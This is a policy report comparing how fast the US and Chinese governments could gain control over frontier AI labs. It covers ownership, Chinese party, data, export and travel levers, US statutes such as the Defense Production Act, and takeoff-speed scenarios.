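# The Timing of State Control over AI in the United States and China

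## What is state control over AI, and why does its timing matter?

State control over AI is a government's practical power to decide what the developers of the most capable AI models train, release, share or withhold. Companies build nearly all of these models today in both the United States and China, but the two governments differ a lot in how quickly they can give a company an enforceable order.

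Suppose a company in California finishes a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job. Officials in Washington and Beijing hear of it in the same week, and both conclude that their own developers should stop publishing, secure their models and work on the government's priorities. One government issues the instructions within days, while the other's lawyers spend months working out whether any statute allows it to. How much the delay harms the slower country depends on how far AI advances in the meantime and whose companies were ahead to begin with.

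### The labs and their owners

A frontier lab is a company or institute that develops the most capable AI models of its time. In late 2026 these are the main ones:

| Lab | Models | Who owns or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it; Microsoft is a large shareholder |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude | Listed company since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini | Alphabet, a listed company |
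| xAI (US) | Grok | SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company |
| Meta (US) | Llama and successors | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls it |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Listed company |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi | Founders and private investors |
| Zhipu (China) | GLM | Listed company |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao | Investors, founder and employees |

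No government owns any of them outright, and shareholdings are a poor guide to who decides. Microsoft came out of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring with about 27% of the company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. The foundation's stake was worth nearly the same, about $140 billion at the end of that year, but only the foundation's comes with control (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

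DeepSeek is the more interesting case because state money has recently gone into it. Liang set up the lab in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, and its first outside funding round left him in charge, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round in October 2026 raised 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion. State investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, contributed about 27% of it, compared with 2% of the first round. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as reported by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

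State investors may hold a little under 5% of DeepSeek; the 27% figure is not their stake in the company. Company registry data from November, reported by 凤凰网 in *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), show 31 new investors entering a partnership that holds about 17% of DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not confirmed that this partnership carries the October round. If it does, and the investors' names match, the state investors' stake is 27% of that 17%. Liang's own firm cut its share of the partnership to 0.0001% but still manages it.

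### Four steps of control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, lays out the likely American path as a staged escalation with outright seizure at the far end. Its stages work as a general scale:

1. Visibility, where officials learn what the labs are building. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government (President Trump later revoked it).
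2. Conditions on release, where a model needs permission or must meet terms before the public gets it. In China every public-facing AI service has to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator first, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare.
3. Operational integration, where the state's own work comes to run on a lab's models, staff or computers. In July 2025 the Pentagon cleared Anthropic's Claude for classified networks, the first frontier model to get there, as Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute.
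4. Ownership. The US government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and by June 2026 both governments were reportedly considering stakes in leading AI companies, as Zhang (2026) noted in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*.

Governments don't have to move from weaker to stronger forms of control in order. Claude was running on classified networks nearly a year before the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026. Chinese state investors bought stakes in DeepSeek, but there are no reports that they gained a say over what it trains.

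Nationalization means the transfer of ownership or full operating control of a company to the state. Soft nationalization is growing state control over companies that remain privately owned, so it includes most of the first three steps as well as small shareholdings. Usage varies, and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market polemic, applies "soft" only to equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. That definition excludes release conditions and chip rules, which give a government leverage even when it owns no shares.

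### Control without ownership, and control without consolidation

A state can control a lab it does not own because the lab needs things the state can grant or refuse, such as permission to release models, electricity, export licences, government contracts and, above all, compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models). *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a government could buy or requisition enough compute to make large training runs impossible outside its own project. The companies would still exist under the same owners, but they could no longer build frontier models.

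This kind of power is uneven, though. A government can block a release with one order, but it needs the consent of several hundred researchers to get their best work, and they can resign. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where officials can compel cooperation more easily than in Washington, but a lab that lost its best engineers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might come to control AI labs, adds that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control. Whether the state controls a lab therefore often has no single answer, because it may control releases completely and research hardly at all.

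Consolidation goes further, bringing several labs' researchers, computing power and findings into one state-directed effort. A government with a veto over every release at five labs would still have five separate labs, each with its own chips, buildings, code and trade secrets, and the staff of each would know little about what the other four had tried. Merging them would mean moving people and machines, choosing one research plan, and deciding who is in charge. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) list as an open research question how a US national project would bring in other AI projects. A government could acquire the veto quickly and the joint project much later, or never, so any claim that one country could take over its AI industry faster than another needs to specify whether it means the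 veto or the joint project.

### Three sources of delay

The time from a development in AI to working state control has three parts. The recognition lag is the time until leaders understand that the development calls for state action. The decision lag runs from that understanding to a lawful or authoritative order. The execution lag runs from the order to working control, or to consolidation if that is the aim.

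Most talk of China's advantage concerns the second part, and to some extent the third. The first can swamp both. Take two invented states. A has sweeping powers over its companies, while B must find a legal basis and then defend it in court. The figures are months:

| | Recognition | Decision | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 9 | 0.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| State B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

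A decides eight times as fast as B and executes twice as fast, but finishes six weeks later because its leaders became aware later. If they had become aware when B's leaders did, A would have had control after four and a half months, more than five months before B.

A powerful state may be slow to recognize what is happening because its leaders are watching for something else. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more concerned with efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Lawfare points out that after Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying it, although it outperforms the domestic chips they can get. Leaders who believed the next few months of model training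 would determine the course of the century would be unlikely to do that. The decision is decent evidence of what China's leaders believed then, but weak evidence of how they would react to a shock.

American leaders have a version of the same problem. Labs understand their technology better than regulators do, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that a breakthrough may therefore catch the government unprepared. But a breakthrough in California would at least happen in the United States, and officials who already use a lab's models will probably hear about it early.

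The three lags also affect one another. Reporting rules, the first step of control, can shorten the recognition lag. Contingency plans and draft orders let a government make part of the decision before the event. Neither helps much if the information never gets from a technical agency to someone who can act on it.

### How fast AI might improve

A ten-month delay could be trivial or fatal, depending on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from noticeably speeding up AI research to far exceeding human ability.

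Writers measure the speed of an AI takeoff in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), collects the main ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He called decades to centuries slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. Even a four-year doubling would be faster growth than anyone has ever seen. The two measures give different results if AI improves enormously inside a lab before anybody deploys it.

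That possibility matters a great deal for recognition. On the gradual view, AI helps AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and officials can notice the effects of each stage outside the lab. On the rapid view, AI systems take over most AI research, each generation helps build a better one, and years of progress fit into months or weeks, possibly before outsiders see any of it. Leaders would then have less time to act and less evidence to guide them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

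A third camp expects bottlenecks to slow progress however much AI contributes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) supports this view with a small simulation in which an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one search for productive actions. When the task was easy, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast, because even random tries soon succeeded. When three quarters of the options were noise, it was 7.5 times as fast. The ratio rose because the ordinary agent slowed from roughly 22 steps to 98, while the superintelligent agent's time barely changed, from 12 steps to 13. A fast takeoff requires both a large speed advantage and a short absolute time, and the paper claims that problems hard enough to reward intelligence also require experiments, each of which takes a minimum amount of time.

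The argument is strongest for drugs, materials and weapons, where tests depend on physical processes that take time. It is weaker for AI research, where experiments are computations and a lab can run many at once, though chips are limited and large training runs are slow. A takeoff that is fast in software and slow in factories seems at least as plausible as one that is uniformly fast or uniformly slow.

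### When a lead becomes decisive

Decisive capability is AI strong enough to give its holder a lasting advantage that rivals cannot overcome. Much of the literature calls this position a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a point past which the leader can hold or widen the lead indefinitely. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion.

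*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that people who favor racing tend to assume a fixed level of AI capability that beats everyone below it, including a rival one level down. The advantage may instead depend on the distance between rivals, so that a state at level 30 dominates one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, a state gains little by reaching a given level only slightly before its rival.

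How much a lead in AI matters depends partly on takeoff speed, the rate at which AI capabilities improve. If AI gains one capability level every six months, a six-month lead is worth one level. If it gains one level a week, the same lead is worth 26 levels. The same capability gap, the number of months by which Chinese frontier models trail the best American ones, could therefore be a minor problem in a slow takeoff and close to irreversible in a fast one.

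Rivals, however, can steal the leader's model, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage or bomb its data centers. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies' security in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 withstands the best efforts of a well-resourced state. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts that even superintelligence could get past every countermeasure protecting a nuclear deterrent. A leader rushing through an intelligence explosion might also lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage. These objections make a permanent monopoly less likely than the race literature tends to assume, but they don't rule it out. Theft in particular gets harder if the leader's government takes over security early.

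### One power or several

How much the lags matter depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts many years, both governments have time to notice, argue, issue orders and correct their mistakes, rivals have time to copy, and several powers probably end up with very advanced AI. If it is short, one government may gain control while the other is still deciding. In the invented example, A's extra six weeks don't matter if takeoff lasts five years, but if it lasts eleven months, only B has control by the end. If it lasts three months, neither government gains control in time, and the most advanced AI in the world belongs to the company that built it.

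A government that takes control of its AI labs before its rival does may still lose the race, because its labs may be a year behind the frontier. State control could speed them up by pooling compute or slow them down by driving out researchers. It would also alert the rival, whose leaders would probably notice a government taking over its labs even if they had missed the significance of a technical result. The Cairo Review sees the biggest danger in each side mistaking the other's partial measures for full militarization.

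## What leverage does the Chinese government have over its AI firms?

The Chinese government can stop an AI company from releasing a model, selling itself to a foreign buyer, ordering a particular chip or sending its chief scientist abroad. It has shown much less ability to make a company do good research for the state. Many agencies hold these powers. Some of the powers are based on published law, and others on unpublished instructions that outsiders know about mainly from press reports citing anonymous sources.

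### Inside the company

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organization in any workplace with three or more party members, and Article 18 of the Company Law obliges companies to give that organization what it needs to operate. In a state-owned firm, the party committee deliberates on major decisions. In a private firm such as DeepSeek, its formal job is to see that the firm follows party policy and the law, and it has no vote on which models the lab trains. The committee can still report to higher party bodies and pass down their instructions, and executives who will soon need a licence have good reason to listen. Outsiders can't tell how often the committees at frontier labs are used this way.

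In December 2024, the Chinese state held no equity in ten of 15 companies that the Science Ministry has named "AI National Champions", according to company filings reviewed by Cheng and Lim (2025) in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. Its average stake across the 15 was 6.17%, or about 3.6% without the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision, in which it held 41.6%. The list includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu or ByteDance.

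Those figures mostly cover listed parent companies, so they miss stakes in subsidiaries, where the state tends to hold its "golden shares". A golden share is a stake of about 1% that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The party first proposed golden shares in 2013 for state media companies. According to Cheng and Lim, a fund under the internet regulator has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of its three board seats. On paper, golden shares are the strongest tool the state has inside a private company. But they began as a way to police content, and there are no reports of a state director using one to change how a lab trains its models.

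A larger minority stake can come with a say in research. In 2014 a subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. The agreement created a strategy committee under iFlytek's board to advise on research priorities and major investments, with at least one seat reserved for China Mobile's nominee. China Mobile also promised not to raise its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

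China Mobile also invested in DeepSeek's October 2026 round, but there is no published evidence that it or the other state investors got similar terms. If they invested through the partnership that Liang Wenfeng's own firm manages, they would normally have no vote in DeepSeek itself. A private side agreement could change that without appearing in the company registry.

The evidence is too weak to establish that the state holds a stake in Moonshot. *DeepSeek’s 1GW Ulanqab Pivot Signals China’s Sovereign Compute Escalation* (Park, 2026) refers to state-backed investors in a $3.5 billion funding round for Moonshot, but it doesn't name them or describe any rights they received, and it appears to be machine-written. State investment in Zhipu is clearer. In March 2025, before its stock-market listing, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included a Hangzhou city fund, and state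 investors from Zhuhai and Chengdu followed within weeks.

Founders also have political ties of their own. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controllers had no formal link to the party-state, and they list the heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com among the members of national political bodies. A seat in such a body gives a founder something to lose, though it doesn't compel them to do anything. Founders learned how quickly political favor can disappear during the crackdown on internet platforms between 2020 and 2022.

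### Permission, data and secrecy

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the model registration system under interim measures that it and six other agencies issued in July 2023. The CAC can hold up a launch until a company changes its training data or the model's answers.

However, the measures apply only to services for the public in China. A lab that trains a model and keeps it for internal use, for example to speed up its own research, doesn't have to register it. If a lab automated most of its research with a model it hadn't yet sold, the registration requirement wouldn't alert the government. Officials would have to find out another way, perhaps through a party committee or a state investor.

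Data law gives the state more power over a company's internal operations. The 2021 Data Security Law lets the state review any handling of data that may affect national security, and the reviewers' decision is final. In September 2026, Gizmodo reported that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

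Western officials more often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The agencies could use the law to obtain a lab's user logs, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or an engineer's assistance. Obstruction that doesn't amount to a crime carries up to 15 days' detention. That penalty is mild, but few Chinese companies would risk refusing a request from state security.

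None of these laws provides for taking over a lab. The clearest legal basis for that is probably the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, which lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities once the national leadership has ordered mobilization. It is a power for war or something close to it.

### Chips, money and government customers

Chinese agencies steer chip purchases largely through informal guidance to companies. Besides discouraging labs from buying the H200, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Two months later, Reuters reported guidance that data centers with state funding should use only domestic AI chips. Officials can issue such instructions in a day, and companies have no published rule to challenge. This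 guidance gives the state real control over compute but leaves labs with weaker hardware.

Incentives are a gentler form of leverage. Local governments offer AI companies subsidies, tax relief, land and investment in return for working on national priorities, and sometimes enforce rules loosely in new fields. Cheng and Lim think governments use incentives because orders have limited effect in a fast-moving industry run by private firms.

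They also doubt the common view that procurement makes Chinese AI companies dependent on government data. The contracts and regulations they examined restrict how suppliers can use that data, and many firms develop their products with synthetic, public or in-house data instead. A lab that sells to the government can lose its customer if it displeases officials, but it wouldn't necessarily lose its training data.

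They conclude overall that the state's relationship with AI firms is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic", which fits the ownership and subsidy evidence fairly well. But they worked from public documents, which they acknowledge don't reveal every channel of influence. The government has also become considerably more coercive since they published in September 2025, mostly over what may leave the country.

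### The measures of 2026

| Measure | Date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order that Meta unwind its purchase of Manus | April | Meta and Manus complied; Manus announced its independence on August 11 |
| Travel approval for top AI staff | Press reports in May; wider from September | In use, without a published rule |
| State Council rules on outbound investment | June 1 | In force since July 1 |
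| State planner's measures implementing them | October 22 | In force since December 1 |
| State Council rules on exit and entry | July 31 | In force since September 15 |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | October 16 | Proposal; comments closed on November 15 |
| Registration before exporting those technologies | October 16 | In force since October 16 |
| National AI legislation | November 3 | Statement of intent |

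Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China. Shortly before the move, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Re-incorporating in Singapore let Butterfly Effect avoid US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI, as China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains.

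Meta bought Manus on December 29, 2025, for more than $2 billion. The Chinese authorities opened an investigation almost immediately, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered Meta to reverse the deal on national security grounds. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that by June Meta had cut off Manus's access to its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Even the state newspaper China Daily called such a reversal rare, in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

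Meta and Manus both complied, although neither had its headquarters in China. The Chinese government could probably put pressure on the people involved more easily than on the companies. According to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese investigators were also looking into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. Founders who want to keep visiting or working in China can't easily ignore such an investigation.

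Manus is the best-documented case of the Chinese state forcing an AI company to change hands, and it took over seven months from purchase to separation. Beijing noticed the deal at once but took about four months to order its reversal, and the separation took more than three months after that. Nobody treated the deal as an emergency, and officials could surely have moved faster if they had.

**Overseas deals.** The June rules target the route that Manus took. They are an administrative regulation, which ranks below a law but above the ministry rules that used to govern outbound investment. *中国对外投资监管整合升级*, by the accounting firm EY (2026), summarizes the main changes. Article 13 forbids moving prohibited technology out of China by posting engineers abroad, organizing staff to work there, or giving technical guidance and training. Article 15 creates a security review for outbound investments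 and later sales of the overseas assets. Fines rise with the size of the investment, and executives who took part in a violation may be personally liable. The regulation left the exact scope of the review to later rules.

The NDRC's implementing measures followed in October. Xinhua's *在制度上更好保障对外投资发展和安全* (2026), an interview with an NDRC official, describes reporting duties that now cover individual residents as well as companies. Chinese investors must, for example, tell the Chinese authorities when a foreign government demands that they hand over technology or data or sell shares. This gives Beijing early warning of forced sales like the one the United States imposed on TikTok.

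**Travel.** Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval to go abroad (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). University researchers in sensitive fields, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies already faced similar restrictions. On September 28 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. This isn't a blanket ban, and it's unclear whether it covers the family of everyone on the list (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*). Officials plan to add more people over time.

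The travel approvals probably rest on older powers, such as a 2012 law that lets ministries stop anyone who might harm national security from leaving, or simply on instructions to employers. Press accounts tend to tie them to the exit and entry rules that took effect on September 15, but the text of those rules doesn't quite support this. Article 4, which Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026) prints in full, lets the Commerce Ministry and other agencies bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. An engineer who needs permission to go on holiday hasn't broken any such rules.

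The new rules are still severe for the people they cover. The exit ban for technology breaches has no stated limit, while the other exit bans in Article 4 last between six months and three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless telling them might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP the outside world will learn how Beijing uses the rules only once there are cases.

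**Exports of technology.** In June and early July the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (the name Zhipu uses abroad). Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters they were about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits under discussion covered both open and closed models. One described two further ideas: treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups.

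The proposal published on October 16 was milder. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Commerce and Science Ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The prohibited items would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that they would also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defense or core government work. Exporting AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities would require a licence.

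The exemptions are wide:

- Foreigners can go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other software query a model), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Installing a model that contains restricted technology on a server abroad would count as an export.
- Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers falls outside the controls.
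- New open-source releases would get automatic licences, as would exports to computing centers that Chinese firms build and run abroad, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, which 凤凰网 published.

The online exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep hold of the technology. A customer in Brazil who queries a model in Hangzhou never receives the weights, and the company can cut the service off. Open-source releases are harder to reconcile with that aim, because anyone who downloads a model can keep it. With an automatic licence, the ministry at least learns what a lab is about to publish, and officials could start refusing licences if they became worried.

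The interim registration duty already gives the government some of this leverage. Since October 16, companies have had to register before selling or licensing any of the listed technologies abroad, or before the technologies' owner comes under foreign control, as happened with Manus. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, had finished registering for open releases and overseas licensing by October 22. The controls themselves will bind companies only when the ministries issue the final list.

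The ministry said it had listened to the main companies while drafting the list. The list was much more lenient than the proposals Reuters had described, so the companies probably had some influence, as Cheng and Lim would expect. But the strictest proposals may never have had much support among officials.

On November 3, the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported. The announcement itself gives the government no new powers, but a general AI law could close the regulatory gap for models that labs use internally, for example by requiring labs to report large training runs.

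### Work with the military

There is good evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses commercial AI, but much weaker evidence that frontier labs build AI for the PLA. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State defense companies and research institutes were the leading suppliers, but many young private firms also won contracts.

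Most claims that particular AI labs have helped the Chinese military come from the US government. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying the company had helped modernize the military. Zhipu disputed this. That June, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence operations and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters couldn't verify the records. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical help with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claim nonsense.

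The procurement count is weaker evidence than it seems because DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military institute can download a model, build a product on it and name DeepSeek in a tender without the lab knowing. The official's further claim, that DeepSeek provided services to PLA research institutes, would matter more, but there is no public documentation for it. The October export proposal suggests that the government has AI agents for national defense or expects to have them soon, but it doesn't identify their makers. Anthropic's work on the Pentagon's classified networks is better documented publicly than any comparable arrangement between a Chinese frontier lab and the PLA.

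### Stopping a lab and steering one

Nearly all of these powers apply when a lab wants to launch a product, order chips, sell to a foreign buyer or send staff abroad. Officials can refuse any of these requests without understanding the research. Running a research program, by contrast, requires choosing which experiments get scarce compute, noticing when an approach has failed and persuading good people to stay. There are no reports of a Chinese agency doing this at a frontier lab.

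The travel rules can keep an engineer in Hangzhou but can't make them work hard on a state project. China may also lose some future researchers because of the rules. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg expects that ambitious specialists will have to decide early in their careers whether to stay or leave.

The closest thing to a test of this leverage came in 2025, when officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the Financial Times, the training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent a team of engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's only to run the finished model, and released the model months late.

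## What does US law allow the government to do to an AI company?

A Chinese official can change a lab's chip orders with a phone call. A US company can legally ignore the same call from an American official unless a statute backs the request. US statutes give the government several quick ways to restrict an AI company and a few ways to have its own orders filled before other customers', but none clearly lets a president take ownership of a frontier lab.

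### Limits that companies can enforce

The separation of state and industry comes from the combined effect of several rules that a company can ask a court to enforce, not from a clause of the Constitution. The most important rule is that the president needs authority from an act of Congress or the Constitution to issue an order. Justice Robert Jackson set out the usual test in 1952. A president is in the strongest position when acting with Congress's authorization and will usually lose when acting against its wishes. When Congress has been silent, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where authority is uncertain. Agencies have also had less freedom to interpret old statutes broadly since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to their readings of ambiguous laws.

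The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property. The Supreme Court held in a 1984 case about pesticide data that trade secrets can count as property, so model weights and training methods probably do too. Compensation would be enormous, since OpenAI alone was worth about $500 billion in 2025, going by Microsoft's stake. But this expense slows the government down less than one might expect, because owners generally sue for the money afterward, and the Treasury pays such judgments from a standing fund without a new vote in Congress. The cost is more likely to deter a planned buyout than a seizure in a panic.

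Due process normally entitles a company to notice, reasons and a chance to answer before it loses property, although in an emergency the hearing can come later. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. Almost two years later, in 2014, an appeals court held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence against it.

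Free speech claims are the least settled. Federal appeals judges have treated software source code as speech, but it's disputed whether model weights or the text a model produces deserve the same protection. A lab would probably have a better case against an order to change its model's output than against a security rule for its data centers. Even a good speech claim can fail when national security is at stake. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed that the law forcing TikTok's sale burdened speech but upheld it a week after hearing the case.

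### The main powers

| Power | Legal basis | When it binds a company |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Defense Production Act, 1950 | Within 10 to 15 working days, or sooner in an emergency |
| Export control | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | The day a letter arrives |
| Emergency economic order | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | The day the president signs |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Defense procurement law, and a 2018 law for other agencies | Possibly within days at the Pentagon; usually 30 days or more elsewhere |
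| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act, 1951 | Only after the company applies for a patent |
| Contract terms | Procurement law | When the company signs |
| Equity stake | Money or authority from Congress | When the company agrees to the deal |

#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War and has three working parts (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work. It also lets the president control who gets scarce goods, which is called allocation. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes powers to collect information and to approve voluntary agreements between companies.

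An AI lab that received a priority order would have to serve the government before its other customers, on its normal commercial terms. Willful refusal is a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. However, the Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply. They also let it reject an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. A lab could use the second exception to refuse an order for an unreleased model that only its researchers run, although Commerce can direct it to accept the order.

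The government has already used the information power on AI labs. President Biden relied on it for his 2023 order on safety tests, and *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported on the start of that scheme. Voluntary agreements can't force a lab to join, but they may matter more for consolidation because they give competing companies a defense against antitrust claims when they work together under a government-approved plan.

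The requirement that an order serve "national defense" excludes very little. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million of DPA money going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, after President Trump formally declared gas capacity essential to defense. A frontier model would surely qualify under a standard that broad.

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. Congress last extended it with a single sentence in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), which took effect when it was signed on September 2 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Congress had not passed a successor by the end of November, but a senator quoted in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) expected another stopgap lasting until February or March,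 which could include the DPA's renewal.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During the first lapse, President George H. W. Bush relied on older mobilization laws to supply the Gulf War. A few sections of the act, including those on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

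#### Export controls and emergency powers

Export controls are probably the fastest way to restrict an AI lab. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that a particular export now needs a license, without publishing a rule first. Congress also exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review of agency action, so a company has fewer grounds to sue. The government used this kind of power to impose temporary controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

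Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, so a strict control on weights or training methods could bar some of a lab's staff from working on them. The Commerce Department published a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, two days before companies had to comply. Export controls generally exclude published technology, which protects models whose weights anyone can download. They also don't let officials choose what an American lab trains for American users.

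Emergency economic powers also depend on a foreign connection. The president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then freeze foreign-owned property and block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. This could cut a lab off from a Gulf investor or its overseas customers, but it does not give the government ownership of the lab. Under these powers, the government can take ownership of even foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

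#### Exclusion and secrecy

Supply-chain laws let agencies keep a supplier they consider risky out of government systems. Contractors may also have to remove the product from their government work, but the laws don't cover the supplier's sales to private customers for unrelated business. Congress wrote them mainly for products that a foreign adversary might use for spying or sabotage, so they are poorly suited to a dispute over contract terms like the Pentagon's with Anthropic in 2026.

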